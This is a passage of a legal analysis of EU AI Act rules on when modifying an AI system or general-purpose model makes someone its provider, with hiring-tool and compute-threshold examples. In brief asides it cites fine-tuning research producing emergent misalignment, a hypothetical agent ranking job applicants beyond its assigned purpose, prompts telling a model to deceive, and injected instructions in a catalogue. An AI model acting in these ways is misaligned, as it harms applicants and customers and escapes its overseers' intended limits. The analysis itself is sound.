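- It modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, even if the same deployer keeps using the system, according to *Article 43* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act. *Recital 128* in the same edition adds that the modified system should be "considered to be a new AI system", and gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example. The recital refers to any change that "may affect" compliance, which is broader than the definition of substantial modification. Recitals only help to interpret a law, but a cautious provider will probably consider both wordings.

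For systems that keep learning after release, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. CERRE adds that the changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

The idea comes from ordinary product safety law. The Commission's Blue Guide of 2022, which explains that law, treats a modified product as new if it meets three criteria:

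1. Someone has modified its original performance, purpose or type in a way the initial risk assessment did not foresee.
2. The nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased.
3. Someone makes the product available or, where relevant, puts it into service.

If a factory converted a water pump to carry acid and then sold it, the pump would probably meet all three conditions. The guide allows providers to treat software updates as maintenance if the updates don't affect compliance. Even when a modified product counts as new, the guide doesn't require its assessment to repeat tests on aspects that the modification didn't affect.

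Under the AI Act's definition, a change can be a substantial modification without increasing risk. CERRE calls the definition direction-neutral because even a change that took a system out of the high-risk class could qualify.

### Who becomes the provider?

If the original provider makes a substantial modification, it remains the provider and needs a new assessment. Other parties can take over the role. *Article 25*, in the Commission's edition as amended in July 2026, says that a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three cases:

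- (a) They put their name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service. A contract can allocate the duties differently.
- (b) They substantially modify such a system and it remains high-risk.
- (c) They change the intended purpose of a system that was not classified as high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

Rebranding needs no technical change, so the provider can change while every hash stays the same.

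Under Article 25(2), the first provider then stops being the provider of "that specific AI system". It presumably remains responsible for the unmodified copies it supplied to other customers. It must also help the new provider comply. Since July 2026, the Act has specified that this help includes, where relevant, supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing.

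The first provider does not have to give this help if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. This exemption makes sense when a system's purpose changes, but it is hard to see how it could apply to a hiring tool that was high-risk from the start.

Article 25(4) may also limit the exemption. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of models, tools or components to agree in writing on the information and help the provider needs. CERRE found it unclear whether a supplier that had forbidden high-risk uses would still have to provide this help. The July amendments, which came after CERRE's analysis, did not settle the point. The amended paragraph exempts free and open-source tools, though not general-purpose models, and contains no exemption for suppliers that forbid high-risk uses.

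### Changes to a hiring tool

CERRE illustrates the rule with a hiring tool. CERRE's research series received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. CERRE says these companies are not responsible for the contents, but they have an interest in a rule that lets them update products freely.

In the example, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs and has passed an assessment for that purpose. The retailer's HR department later also uses it to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds in performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. If the initial assessment did not anticipate these changes, CERRE considers them likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider.

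CERRE also describes four smaller changes and leaves their status open. In one, the retailer keeps the tool as it is but uses it for every job it advertises. On a literal reading, the purpose has changed, because the assessment covered only entry-level roles. Reassessment also makes practical sense, because a tool that has ranked only cashiers would now rank accountants. But both uses fall under the same entry in Annex III, and CERRE says the law is unclear about how far a purpose can expand within one entry. A move from one entry to another is much more likely to count.

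In another variant, the HR department regularly retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications. This could change every weight without making the system a new one, provided the retraining was planned in the initial assessment. The exemption for systems that continue to learn may not apply, since Recital 128 describes such systems as adapting automatically and here a department decides when to retrain. The general exception for planned changes would still apply. But retraining can shift results between demographic groups, and a large unplanned shift could affect compliance.

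The HR department might instead use the vendor's settings screen to lower the shortlist cut-off and change how much each criterion counts towards the score. The vendor must have expected customers to use the screen, but it may not have assessed every combination of settings. If years of experience made up 90% of the score, young applicants might rarely reach the shortlist. The vendor could reduce the uncertainty by restricting the settings to a range it has assessed.

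Finally, the vendor might replace the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer version whose predictions are significantly more or less accurate. Whether the tool then counts as a new system depends on what the initial assessment anticipated. If it does, the vendor needs a new assessment. The retailer remains a deployer because it has changed nothing.

The table shows how each change would affect the two kinds of hash. It assumes that the video feature uses a separate model and that job descriptions are inputs, not part of the system prompt.

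| Change | What it affects | Weight hash of the ranking model | Deployment digest | Substantial modification? | Provider, if it is one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotions, staff data and video analysis | Purpose, data and tools | Same | New | Likely, if unplanned | Retailer |
| Use for every advertised job | Purpose | Same | Same | Unclear | Retailer |
| Retraining on recent applications | Model | New | New | No, if planned and within limits | Retailer |
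| New scoring weights and cut-off | Settings | Same | New | Depends on the range assessed | Retailer |
| New underlying model | Model | New | New | Depends on what was planned | Vendor |

A change to the prompt or tools can count too. CERRE suggests that official guidance should distinguish between changes to the model, the system around it, its safeguards and the organisation that runs it. Its examples of system changes include new tools, a new scaffold, and revised prompts that unlock new capabilities. Adding a line to the hiring tool's prompt that tells it to mark down gaps in employment would disadvantage many parents and might well affect compliance, even though the model's weights would stay the same. A planned retraining, however, might have no legal effect even if it altered billions of weights.

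Organisational changes may not show up in any file. If the retailer cut the time staff have to check each rejection from five minutes to thirty seconds, human oversight would suffer but both hashes would stay the same.

### Who draws the baseline?

The initial assessment largely determines which later changes make a system count as new, so CERRE describes the breadth of that assessment as a strategic choice for the provider. If the provider plans for retraining and a range of settings, it spares its customers new assessments, but if it plans for almost nothing, they risk becoming providers themselves whenever they adjust the tool.

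Outside review of this choice is limited. Vendors of hiring tools do their own conformity assessments, whereas the FDA reviews a medical device's change plan before the manufacturer can use it. Authorities can inspect a hiring tool later, but by then a vague plan could have covered several years of changes.

A plan with numerical limits would be easier to enforce. Suppose the tool's shortlisting rates for men and women differ by 2 percentage points, and the plan allows retraining as long as the gap doesn't exceed 4 points. If each retraining widens the gap by half a point, the fifth takes it to 4.5 and breaks the limit. Someone who compared each version only with the previous one would see five small changes and might approve them all. CERRE suggests that the EU's AI Office could require a periodic check on whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification, but it warns that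 this would add to the compliance burden.

It can also be unclear when a changed version is legally in use. Providers often test an update on some of their users. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. For high-risk systems, Article 60 allows such tests under safeguards that include a testing plan, registration and informed consent. If the vendor sent 5% of CVs to an updated tool without these safeguards, an authority might regard that as deploying a modified system, which could require a new assessment before the trial began.

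### Why agents are hard to place

The modification rule starts from an assessed system with a stated purpose, and a general-purpose agent may have neither. If its provider never classed it as high-risk, it will not have had a conformity assessment, so there is no baseline for judging later changes. The relevant test is then whether someone changes its purpose under Article 25(1)(c).

In an example from CERRE, a company builds a tool for ranking job applicants on a licensed general-purpose assistant. The company becomes the provider because of the purpose it uses the assistant for, even if the assistant stays the same.

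The answer is less clear when a company gives the same assistant to all its staff. HR employees may rank candidates themselves but ask the assistant to summarise CVs or compare applicants' skills. University staff may use an assistant to write exam questions and sample solutions, then grade the exams by hand. CERRE warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers of high-risk systems. A very high threshold would also cause problems, because an employer could ask for a series of summaries and comparisons that amounted to a ranking.

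A provider can argue that a system with a listed use is not high-risk because it performs only a preparatory task. If the authorities disagree, the provider will need good records of how it reached its own conclusion.

Agents can also take on a purpose nobody gave them. Suppose the pump firm tells its agent to get a new production line running by June. The agent finds that the firm is short of machinists, compares twenty CVs and invites three people to interview. Nobody deployed it for recruitment, yet ranking applicants is a high-risk use. CERRE considers Article 25(1)(c) poorly suited to such cases because it is written for deliberate changes of purpose. Responsibility could lie with the company that gave the agent the ability to plan and use tools, or with the firm that connected it to the CVs. The firm could avoid the problem by blocking the agent's access to applicants' files. Ordinary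 software can enforce that limit, and a deployment digest can cover it.

A change can also spread through a chain of systems. In CERRE's hospital example, four vendors supply one system each. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery. System B uses the estimate when suggesting doses of anaesthetic, and system C uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. System D helps allocate beds, partly based on C's output. A's provider then releases a planned update that makes A more accurate for elderly patients.

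Suppose C monitors patients more closely if A puts their risk of death above 10%, and A now gives one patient a risk of 8% instead of 12%. C will be slower to raise an alarm for this patient, although C itself has not changed. C's makers chose the threshold for A's old estimates, so the better estimate may lead to worse care. CERRE points out that the risk of the whole chain can change without a substantial modification to any single system, and that it is unclear who would be responsible. A digest of C's files would not reveal the problem either.

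Out-Law reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification cover cases where several components jointly influence a decision. But these guidelines concern which systems are high-risk, which is a different question from when an update makes a system new.

### The dates and the missing guidance

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed whether or not the standards are finished, and advises companies not to plan on another extension.

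Older systems come under a separate test. If a provider lawfully placed at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep supplying units of the same "type and model" without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A significant design change ends this exemption. A vendor that sells its first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore sell identical copies for years. This gives vendors a reason to launch before the deadline and then put off improvements that would bring the tool under the Act.

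This test differs from the one for substantial modifications. A system's purpose can change without its design changing, so using an old tool for a different kind of decision might satisfy one test and not the other. An old system may also never have had a conformity assessment, so there would be no record of which changes its provider planned.

For providers, guidance on these questions is overdue. The Act requires the Commission to develop guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*). The Commission's list of planned documents, reproduced in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, includes both, but neither appeared to be available in early December 2026. The Commission released its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation in May. CERRE would like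 the missing guidelines to list changes that do and don't count. EU guidance on medical devices already does this for software, with a decision flowchart.

### A parallel test in cybersecurity law

The closest existing model is the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for software and connected devices. Its definition of a substantial modification, in Article 3(30), has much the same structure. A change to a product on the market counts if it affects compliance with the essential security requirements or modifies the purpose for which the product was assessed. The definition does not expressly exempt foreseen changes, but draft Commission guidance came close to doing so with a test of whether an update brings risks that the original assessment did not anticipate. According to CERRE, the draft's factors included new ways to attack the product and changes in the likelihood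 or impact of known risks.

The Commission published the final, non-binding guidance on 27 July 2026. According to *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, the guidance explains substantial modification, among other subjects, and contains 67 practical examples. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and its main obligations start on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for hiring tools.

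The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act can treat the same update differently. Suppose a software company sells AI agents that buy parts, and it adds a payment tool to them. The AI Act's modification rule would not apply, because buying parts is not a high-risk use. The Cyber Resilience Act's rule could well apply, because an attacker who hides instructions in a supplier's catalogue might now be able to steal money directly. Retraining that made a hiring tool less fair to women could have the opposite result, because it might breach the AI Act without creating a security risk.

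### What the rule means for an agent's identity

None of the three anchors matches the AI Act's idea of when a system stays the same. A planned retraining gives the hiring tool a new weight hash and a new digest, but legally it can remain the same system. Using the tool for every job changes neither hash but may make it a new system. Rebranding changes the provider but doesn't make the system new. CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) argues that legal duties should follow meaningful changes in risk and not minor technical adjustments, but a hash can't show which kind of change has occurred.

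The Act is closer to the operator anchor in that it always assigns the provider's duties to a particular person or organisation. When someone else's modification makes a system new, the duties pass to the modifier. But the provider answers for compliance with the Act, which doesn't make it the party that owes a supplier money. (Separate rules cover product liability and changes to general-purpose models, the latter based partly on computing power.)

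Outsiders may not know that the provider has changed. The Act requires providers to register high-risk systems in an EU database, but a retailer that became the provider without realising it would not register. According to CERRE, the Act also doesn't appear to require a third party to tell the original provider about a modification. The tool might still display the vendor's name, so a rejected applicant could complain to the wrong company.

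An identity record for a high-risk agent would therefore need more than a name and a digest, and could include the current provider, the assessed purpose, the digest of the assessed version and the changes the provider planned. An inspector could compare the running version with the assessed one and check whether any differences fell within the plan. To detect a change of purpose, the inspector would also have to look at how people were using the agent. For example, the retailer's job advertisements would be better evidence of how it used its hiring tool than the tool's files.

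## When does someone who changes a general-purpose model become its provider in EU law?

The pump firm's purchasing agent isn't a high-risk system, so the firm can change it without triggering the rule on substantial modifications. But the AI Act has separate rules for the general-purpose model inside the agent, and a firm that changes such a model can become the provider of the changed version.

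A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many different systems. The European Commission's first test is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A model that generates text or images normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations. The research group Epoch AI has counted at least 201 models above that level, according to The Stack.

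Providers of these models have to document them, inform the firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", a class meant for the most capable models, have further duties, such as assessing large-scale risks and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

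### The one-third test

The Act mentions that people may fine-tune general-purpose models into new ones, but it doesn't specify when this makes them providers. In guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission (2025) proposes that a downstream modifier (a party other than the original provider that doesn't act on its behalf) becomes the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

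Developers often keep that figure secret. If a modifier can't be expected to know it and can't estimate it, one of two fallbacks applies:

- For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²².

The fallback is usually stricter than the main test. Suppose an ordinary general-purpose model took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A modifier who knew this could use up to 10²⁴ operations without becoming the provider, but the limit would be 30 times lower for one who had no way of estimating the figure. A vendor that keeps its training compute secret can therefore limit how much its customers are free to modify the model.

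The Commission expects training on this scale to change a model enough that other firms need new documentation, and to use enough new data to raise copyright questions. If the original model has systemic risk, the original provider also can't reasonably foresee how a modification this large will change that risk. The threshold is relative because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. A single fixed threshold would let firms retrain small models far more extensively than large ones.

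### Why it matters who makes the change

The one-third test doesn't apply to the original developer. In the Commission's view, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, and any later training by the developer belongs to the same model, even after release. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that such training never creates a new model. A developer could double a model's training compute and still have the same model in law, but a customer who did the same would become a provider, even if the two sets of weights had the same hash.

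This is a reasonable way to assign duties, because the original developer already has to keep the model's documentation up to date and, for a model with systemic risk, keep assessing the risks. But it means that a supplier can't conclude that a model's behaviour has stayed the same just because it is legally still the same model.

The Commission's April 2025 draft treated developers and modifiers more alike than the final guidelines do. The table compares the two, using the summary of the draft in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

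| | Draft, April 2025 | Final guidelines, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute above which a model normally counts as general-purpose | 10²² operations | 10²³ operations |
| Later training by the original developer | A distinct model above about 3 × 10²¹ operations | Always the same model |
| Modifying an ordinary general-purpose model | Provider above about 3 × 10²¹ operations | Provider above a third of the original compute |
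| Modifying a model with systemic risk | Provider above about 3 × 10²⁴ operations | Provider above a third of the original compute |

It can be unclear who made a change. If the pump firm uploads its past orders to the vendor's fine-tuning service, the firm chooses the data, but the vendor trains the model and keeps the weights. The Commission would decide case by case, and control over the weights may be an important factor. If the vendor counts as the modifier, the fine-tuned version is legally still the original model.

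The firm could be a provider even though it never sells its model. The Commission treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others. Ordering the bearings that go into every pump might well qualify.

### What a new provider has to do

A modifier who becomes a provider normally has duties only for the modification. If the pump firm crossed the threshold by training its model on engineering manuals, it would have to document that training, summarise the manuals and adopt a copyright policy for them. It wouldn't have to document the vendor's original training.

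A modifier who becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk also has to notify the Commission and take on additional duties, including risk assessment and cybersecurity.

A firm below the threshold may still have duties as the provider of the system it builds around the model, including one that directly concerns an agent's identity. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission's July 2026 guidelines on transparency require an agent that interacts with people to disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for.

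### How small is ordinary fine-tuning?

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as

6 × parameters × tokens.

For each token, running the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

Suppose the pump firm fine-tunes a model with 32 billion parameters on 6,000 past orders of 500 tokens each, or 3 million tokens in total. This takes

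6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10⁶) ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁷ operations.

Even the lower fallback is about 58,000 times higher, as the table shows.

| Training data for the 32-billion-parameter model | Operations | How far below the lower fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 orders, used once | 5.8 × 10¹⁷ | About 58,000 times |
| 6,000 orders, used ten times | 5.8 × 10¹⁸ | About 5,800 times |
| 1 billion tokens | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | About 170 times |
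| 174 billion tokens | 3.3 × 10²² | At the threshold |

On a GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the firm's fine-tuning would take 24 minutes. Reaching the lower fallback would take about 23,000 hours and cost roughly $46,000 at $2 an hour. A medium-sized company could afford that, so the lower fallback could matter in practice. Reaching the higher one would cost a hundred times as much.

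If the original compute is known and the modifier trains the whole model, the parameter count cancels out and the test depends only on the amount of training data. For a model originally trained on 15 trillion tokens, the modifier would become a provider after training it on more than 5 trillion.

Behaviour can change with far less data. After Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Because the one-third test is only indicative, the Commission could treat such a small modification as significant. But misalignment doesn't fit the main criterion well either. Lying more readily doesn't make a model more general or capable, and an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model may be too weak to pose a systemic risk even if it lies.

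### The case for counting compute

A compute test is predictable because a firm can estimate the compute before training, and a regulator can check the estimate against the firm's records. Showing that fine-tuning hasn't made a model more dangerous takes many trials, which a large vendor can run more easily than a small pump maker. Much fine-tuning is also harmless, as Betley and colleagues found with secure code, so a rule that made every modifier a provider would create a lot of paperwork without improving safety much. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold and describes the test as primarily forward-looking.

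However, if one firm modifies a model using 30% of the original compute and a second firm modifies the result using another 30%, neither crosses the threshold, although together they have used 60%. The April draft partly addressed this by also making a modifier the provider of a model with systemic risk if the modifier's training took the total compute past 10²⁵ operations. The final guidelines' section on modifiers doesn't repeat this condition, though the Act's presumption of systemic risk is still based on cumulative compute.

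An alternative is to measure the change in behaviour. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) consider comparing the two versions' capabilities or their answers to individual questions in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre. They also consider indirect measures, such as the compute and data used for the modification. The European Commission (2025) reports that a series of studies that includes this one informed its guidelines, and it chose one of the indirect measures.

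### Adding a scan of consequences

Hacker and Holweg's article *The regulation of fine-tuning*, hosted by the University of Oxford, proposes keeping the one-third test and adding a second one. Their main objection is that compute is a poor guide to risk when a small intervention can change a model's behaviour. They were responding to the April draft, but this objection also applies to the final version.

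Their second test is a scan of the modification's consequences. It draws on failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to list the ways a product could fail and rank them by severity, likelihood and how hard they are to detect. A modifier who finds a major new risk becomes a provider, even if the modification used little or no compute. If the new risk is systemic, the modifier also takes on the extra duties for models with systemic risk. The table applies both tests to some of Hacker and Holweg's examples, assuming the fine-tuning is small.

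| Change | One-third test | With the scan of consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data | Not a provider | Generally not a provider |
| Fine-tuning on news reports about named people | Not a provider | Provider, because the model might invent accusations against them |
| Letting the model search an ordinary company archive | Test doesn't apply | Not a provider |
| Letting it search a nuclear oversight agency's files | Test doesn't apply | Probably a provider |
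| Adding a system prompt that tells it to deceive people | Test doesn't apply | Possibly a provider |

The scan can therefore cover changes that do not alter the weights. If the pump firm told its agent to invent rival quotes, the weight hash would stay the same, but the firm might become the provider of a modified model.

Hacker and Holweg would not apply the rules for general-purpose models to every danger. In one of their examples, an AI maintenance assistant relies on an out-of-date manual and a worker gets hurt. They would normally leave this case to liability law and the rules for high-risk systems, because the fault lies in the choice of documents, not in the model.

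The scan would make the law less predictable, since two careful firms could reach opposite conclusions about the same change. The modifier also has an incentive to find no major risk. And a scan can detect only risks somebody thinks of. Before Betley and colleagues published their results, a firm scanning a dataset of insecure code would probably have worried that the model would write insecure programs, not that it would praise Nazi ideology. A short behavioural test after fine-tuning would be a useful addition.

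### How companies classify themselves

*Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), a guest post by practitioners on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes two approaches that companies can take. A cautious company assumes that any adaptation of a model could make it a provider, and documents each one. A more pragmatic company assumes it becomes a provider only if its changes cross the compute threshold or clearly alter the model's behaviour, generality or risk. The second approach takes less work, but the company may need stronger arguments if an authority challenges it.

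In one case, an IT company wrote prompts for chatbots based on OpenAI's GPT-4, connected them to customers' internal documents and sold the platform under its own name. The company concluded that it was the provider of a system but not of the model, since its changes did not significantly affect the model's risk. It still kept technical documentation as a precaution.

A company could become a general-purpose model's provider by putting its own name on the model if courts accepted another of Hacker and Holweg's arguments, that the Act's rule on rebranding high-risk systems should extend to general-purpose models. A company called Prompt would then become the provider of a model it offered as "PromptCompany-GPT", but it could avoid this by choosing an invented name such as "UnicornGPT".

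The other case is Unique AI, a Swiss company that supplies agents to banks and insurers. With advice from a law firm, it concluded that it was usually a distributor, because it added prompts, document search and database queries without altering the underlying model. These additions would completely change an agent's deployment digest, but on this view they don't affect who provides the model. Both companies classified themselves. Endal and colleagues don't report that any authority has reviewed either decision.

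The boundary between a model and a system is unclear. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that because the Act does not clearly define an AI model, it is uncertain when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. For example, a separate adapter file could count as part of a changed model or as a component added to the system around an unchanged model.

### Enforcement and possible revision

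The guidelines aren't legally binding, but according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, they will guide enforcement. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests from the Commission's AI Office to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The Mondaq article describes two sets, one about safety and security and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that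 the requests don't in themselves establish a breach. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, so outsiders can't tell whether any were downstream modifiers.

The one-third test appeared to be unchanged in early December 2026. Mayer Brown's update of 30 July still gives the threshold of 10²³ operations, although it dates the guidelines to 2026, while CMS's *General-purpose AI models* dates them to 18 July 2025. The test could change, because LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note listed a review of compute thresholds among the year's priorities. Each fallback is a third of another threshold, so it would change if that threshold did.

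### Liability as a manufacturer

A modifier who isn't a provider under the AI Act may still be liable for harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it makes manufacturers liable for damage from defects, whether or not the manufacturer was careless. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service also counts as a manufacturer.

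Under the Directive, product safety rules determine whether a modification is substantial. If those rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it was unforeseen and creates a hazard or increases the risk, which is much like the Blue Guide's test. Compute is irrelevant to this second test. Suppose the pump firm fine-tunes a model on 6,000 repair reports and sells it as a maintenance assistant. If the fine-tuning leads the assistant to omit the instruction to cut the power, and a mechanic is injured, the firm could be liable as a manufacturer, even though the fine-tuning used tens of thousands of times less compute than the AI Act's threshold.

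Hacker and Holweg would prefer the two laws to match, so that a modifier who became a new provider would also become a new manufacturer, and vice versa. Their hybrid test makes this easier because it considers risk as well as compute. Under the Commission's test alone, a firm could be liable for damage caused by a modification that the model rules did not require it to document.

A modifier can escape liability by showing that the defect lies in a part of the product the modification didn't affect. This is difficult to show for a neural network, because fine-tuning may adjust every weight slightly. Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping a copy of the base model and testing whether it produces the same harmful output. If it doesn't, the modification is more likely to be the cause. A court could confirm that the copy is the right base model by checking it against a weight hash the vendor published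 at release.

The Directive wouldn't help the bearing maker collect an unpaid invoice, because only individuals can claim compensation under it. They can claim for death and injury, for damage to property unless they use it only for work, and for the loss of data that they don't use for work at all. The bearing maker would still have to rely on its contract with the pump firm.
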